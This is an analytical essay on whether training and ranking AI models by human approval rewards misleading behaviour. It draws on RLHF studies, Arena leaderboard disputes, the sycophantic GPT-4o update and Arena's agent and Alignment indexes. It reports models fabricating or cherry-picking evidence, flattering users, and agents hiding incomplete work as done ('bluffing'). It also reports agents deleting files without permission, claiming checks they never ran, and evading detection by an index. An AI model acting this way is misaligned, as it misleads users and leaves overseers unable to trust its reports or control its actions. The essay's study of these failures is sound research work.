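In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct, using reading-comprehension questions and programming problems with known solutions. People approved more of the model's answers after RLHF, but the model was no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and by 18.3 on the programming problems. The trained models invented evidence or cherry-picked it from the texts, and their incorrect programs were harder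 to read.

This would be the most direct evidence for the argument, but it is in doubt. A critique posted on the forum LessWrong in 2025 traced much of the effect to bugs that made the training setup unrealistic and easy to exploit. The critics corrected one of the experiments and did not find the effect, though they did not dispute that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead. The time limits also matter, since people with an hour to read a program might catch what they miss in ten minutes. This step therefore rests mainly on the simpler experiments, which show that raters can be misled but not how far training leads models to mislead them.

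Another objection is that the step relies on too narrow an idea of quality. A friendly tone has value to readers who enjoy it, and clear formatting saves time. Arena takes this view of style, and worries more that a stylish answer will hide plain errors. That narrower worry is easier to defend, because many users would stand by their preference for a friendly answer, but few would stand by their preference for a confident one after learning that it was wrong.

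### Llama 4 Maverick

Developers have good reason to care about approval. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major lab uses Arena's ranking. Llama 4 Maverick is the best-known example of a model that a developer prepared for it.

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a second-place Arena score of 1417 for Maverick. Meta noted in small print that the score belonged to an experimental version optimized for conversation. That version wrote long, chatty answers with many emojis, and Meta had not released it for download. LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to voters. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the battles so that people could read the answers.

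Style control, the standard correction for length and Markdown, lowered the experimental version from second place to fifth. The version Meta had released came in 32nd, so the correction removed only a small part of the gap between them. Adding emojis and tone to the regression lowered the experimental version's rank further. It's unclear how much of the remaining gap was due to style, because training for conversation may also have made the model better at understanding what people meant or staying on topic.

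The case shows that a developer can climb many places in Arena's ranking by fitting a model to its voters. The version of Meta's model that people could download didn't have the extra tuning, so the case doesn't show that the practice made Meta's product worse.

### Private tests and training on votes

Maverick's experimental version was one of many. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues analyzed 2 million battles and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They argue that a few large developers could test many versions privately, publish only the best result and collect far more data than their competitors. Models from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, ten times the highest daily share for the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes open models.

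LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* accepts some of the recommendations but disputes several of the facts.

| Disputed point | Singh and colleagues | LMArena |
|---|---|---|
| Who can test privately | A few preferred developers, under an unstated policy | Any developer, if capacity allows, under a policy published in March 2024 |
| Effect of publishing the best of many versions | Over 100 points in a simulation | About 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, then shrinking to zero |
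| Effect of training on Arena data | Arena-Hard win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9% | Arena-Hard has 500 fixed prompts and an LLM judge, so this says nothing about Arena's voters |
| Open models' share of the data | 8.9% for fully open models | 40.9%, counting models such as Llama and Gemma |

The last disagreement is mostly about definitions. Singh and colleagues give 8.9% for fully open models and a separate 29.7% for models whose weights are public but whose training data or code is not. Together these make 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

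LMArena is probably right about how much chance inflates a score picked as the best of many. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest score among 50 equally good versions would then be about 14 points too high on average, which is close to LMArena's estimate. Fresh votes after release would correct this error. LMArena also promised to label a score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes, if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel.

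But some versions of a model really do please voters more than others. Suppose the true appeal of 27 versions varies with a standard deviation of 20 points. The most appealing one will be about 40 points above their average, and new votes will confirm this lead because it isn't due to luck. LMArena argues that any sizable gain must come from real improvements to the model, and that a benchmark is meant to help developers find their best version. This is true by definition if "best" means most liked by visitors, but votes alone, however many there are, can't establish which version is most accurate or most useful.

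When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate more than doubled, a gain of about 200 Elo-style points. An LLM did the judging, so LMArena is right that the experiment doesn't measure how many human votes such training would win. The result does suggest that training on Arena's prompts and votes can help a model on similar prompts. Some of that gain may be useful, because the prompts come from real people.

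Both sides have interests in the dispute. Several of Singh's coauthors work at Cohere, which competes on Arena and had tested private versions there as part of the study. LMArena depends on developers' participation.

### The GPT-4o update

Approval influenced both the training of the flattering GPT-4o update and the decision to launch it. OpenAI released the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28, after users had shared examples of the model praising bad ideas.

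OpenAI describes a combination of changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, that had each looked helpful separately. It still considers the user ratings it added to the reward generally useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and notes that user feedback can favor agreeable answers.

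None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy. Results looked good in both its standard evaluations and its A/B tests, in which some users get the new version while others keep the old one. The main warning was the expert testers' unease, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response.

It is unclear how much the ratings contributed to the fault, because OpenAI relied on its own judgment and did not publish a comparison with a version trained without them. Users helped expose the fault within three days. People who had liked individual answers could see the pattern once they compared conversations, which suggests that approval is more informative when people have more evidence.

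Developers never select models on approval alone. They also test knowledge, coding and safety, and customers would abandon a likeable model that broke their software. These checks limit how much selecting for approval can change a model, but they are less effective for traits that no other test measures. OpenAI's launch process, for example, had no test for sycophancy.

### Do the traits spread?

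On prompts that need only a few words in reply, the answers from OpenAI's models became much shorter between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2. If approval decided everything and raters always wanted more text, answers would have kept getting longer. Developers can evidently hold a trait back once they notice it and decide it's a fault, but length is unusually easy to notice because anyone can count words.

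The broadest evidence on accuracy comes from Arena's audit, which found that preference scores had risen over time for nearly all developers, but that only OpenAI's flagship models had also steadily become more factual. Google's and Anthropic's had stayed at about the same level over the previous year. Some models had become less factual. Grok 4.1 was much less factual than the Grok 4 released in July 2025, though later versions recovered some of the loss. The Gemini 2.5 models were still Google's most factual.

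These trends fit a mild form of the argument, since approval rose and accuracy often didn't. They give little support to the stronger claim that selecting for approval generally makes models less accurate. Grok 4.1 may have become less factual for reasons unrelated to approval, and OpenAI's record shows that approval and accuracy can improve together.

The same audit found a weak positive correlation between models' preference scores and their factuality. If a similar correlation holds among the answers or model versions that a developer chooses from, selecting for approval will improve accuracy slightly. With a correlation of 0.1, choosing the most approved candidate improves accuracy only a tenth as much as choosing the most accurate one. Selecting for approval reduces accuracy only if the correlation among those candidates is negative, as it might be when the accurate answer is "I don't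 know".

Arena found that most of the models voters like best lose points as the ranking gives more weight to factuality. This would happen even if voters didn't prefer falsehoods. Similarly, the tallest people in a room will mostly rank lower by weight than by height. Tall people tend to be heavier, but height and weight don't match perfectly, and nobody can rank higher than first.

### What votes are good for

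Arena's votes carry information about quality. The ranking agrees fairly well with indexes built from capability tests, and the gains since 2023 are far too large for longer answers to explain. A model that misunderstands questions or writes broken code will usually lose to one that doesn't.

Users' tastes also matter in their own right. If someone asks for a bedtime story and prefers the warmer of two, no expert's opinion should override that choice. A developer who ignored such preferences would still have to decide how warm a story should be, and would probably rely on the taste of a few employees.

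Many tasks also have no answer key. Nobody can write a program that checks a letter of condolence or a plan for a difficult conversation with a relative. Waiting to see how the relative reacts takes time, and the reaction depends on much besides the advice. For such tasks, approval is often the best evidence available, although it will favor advice that people like to hear.

The argument is strongest when a rater can't see what matters, as with a false medical claim or an unfinished piece of work, and has almost no force for something like the bedtime story, where the rater sees everything that matters. Most answers fall in between, which is why developers and leaderboards have begun to combine approval with other evidence.

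### Experts, answer keys and fact checks

Experts can recognize errors that other users miss, but length can still sway them, as it did the lawyers in *JudgmentBench*. An expert who reads two answers and picks one is still giving approval, though it is better informed. Checking the claims is a different task that takes far more work, and it helps only if the findings can affect decisions about the model. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would be willing to block a launch because of testers' concerns even when A/B tests looked good.

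Verifiable tasks come closest to avoiding this problem, because a proof checker or a set of software tests gives the same result however charming the answer is. But tests are limited by what they cover, and a program can pass every test and be impossible to maintain. An AI agent can cover more by opening an application and using it before judging it. Arena reported in November 2026 that reinforcement learning with a reward based only on such interaction added 50 Arena points, so some of what makes an application work evidently also earns approval.

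Arena's factuality ranking brings checking to ordinary conversation. A system extracts claims from both answers and has search agents estimate the probability that each is true. The answer with the higher average wins the factuality comparison, by a margin that depends on the difference. A single set of model scores then has to fit both kinds of result, by minimizing

total loss = (1 − w) × loss on votes + w × loss on factuality

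Here w is the weight on factuality, 25% by default. The ranking uses only votes at w = 0 and only factuality at w = 1. This approach targets the errors that style might conceal and, unlike style control, does not penalize an answer for being long or well formatted.

The average also gives models an incentive to make fewer, safer claims. Suppose answer A makes 4 claims that are each 95% likely to be true, and answer B makes 12 that are each 90% likely. On average, A would contain 3.8 true claims and 0.2 false ones, and B would contain 10.8 true claims and 1.2 false ones. The audit favors A, which is right if a false claim could do serious harm and wrong if the reader wanted a broad overview. An answer with no checkable claims scores the same as a truthful one. Only the votes discourage this kind of caution, so the ranking needs the votes and the audit to correct each other.

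The audit also excludes opinions and anything else that web sources can't confirm or refute. People's trust in a recommendation may depend more on its tone than on its facts, so a model could score well on both measures and still give poor advice.

### Arena's signals for agents

Agents that write files and run programs leave more evidence than chat answers do. In June 2026, Arena opened a leaderboard that randomly assigns models to users' sessions and measures the results. Because the assignment is random, differences in the average results come from the models and not from the users or tasks they get. The first version averaged five signals.

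| Signal | What counts in the model's favor | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on a task is "approve" | User |
| Praise and complaint | The user's messages contain more praise than complaints | User |
| Steerability | The user accepts the fix after correcting the agent | User |
| Command-line recovery | The agent needs few attempts after a failed command | Computer |
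| Tool hallucination | The agent doesn't call a tool that doesn't exist | Computer |

Three of the five are still forms of approval. They draw on more information than a vote on two chat answers, because a user who has opened the finished spreadsheet knows more about the work being judged. But agents also do work that users don't inspect. Arena found that agents occasionally leave part of a job undone and present it as complete, which it calls "bluffing".

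Suppose one agent completes 80 of 100 tasks and admits that it failed at the other 20. A second agent completes 75, admits 5 failures and hides 20. If users notice only 5 of the hidden failures and approve of everything that looks finished, the first agent gets 80 approvals and the second gets 90. Random assignment can't correct this, because it lets us estimate how much approval each agent causes, and hiding failures causes more approval.

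Style has less influence on the signals that come from the computer, but these have had other faults. According to Arena's changelog, the command-line score sometimes counted correct tests and empty searches as errors, and gave no credit to agents that made no mistakes. In October 2026, Arena replaced it with a score for failures per command and had an LLM judge decide what counts as a failure. This is a narrower and more factual question than which of two answers is better, but model judges still have biases. In a separate study, Arena found that they prefer their own responses 70% more often than people prefer those same responses.

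Arena's current agent index, which no longer lists tool hallucination, combines four signals: task completion, praise and complaint, steerability, and reliability on the command line. Approval therefore remains a substantial part of the index, even though users now have more to judge by.

### The Alignment Index

The Alignment Index, which Arena launched on October 8, 2026, measures failures that approval tends to miss. Arena lists unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive claims of completion among them. The agent that hid 20 failures should score worse on the index than the one that admitted them, if the index detects the deception.

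The first edition compared 27 models across 90,000 real sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers, and Arena reports that alignment has improved across generations. Arena also found leading models deleting files without permission and claiming to have made checks they never performed. The improvement is evidence against the simple view that selecting for approval makes every new generation less honest. It doesn't show what selecting for approval alone would have produced, because developers also train models specifically to behave well.

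The index is less reliable at ranking models on rare failures. If the sessions were evenly divided, each model had about 3,300. A model that deletes someone's files without permission once in 1,000 sessions would do so about three times, and a model that does it twice as often, about seven times. Chance could easily reverse their order. Models are much easier to rank on common, minor failures, although the rare ones may do most of the harm.

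The other difficulty is detecting failures. An agent's record can show that it never ran a test it claims to have run, but it is harder to tell from the record alone whether the agent had permission for an action, or whether a misleading summary was deceptive or careless. If developers start choosing versions by this index, as they did with votes, they will favor versions whose failures it doesn't detect, as well as versions that fail less. This would be bias substitution at the level of whole models.

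Still, the index eases the problem, because an auditor can compare what an agent wrote with what it did, while a voter has to judge from the writing alone. The two can differ greatly. 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) reports that in Arena's first safety ranking for agents, which covers 15 open-weight models, the agent had already begun to act before it refused in 29.5% of cases.
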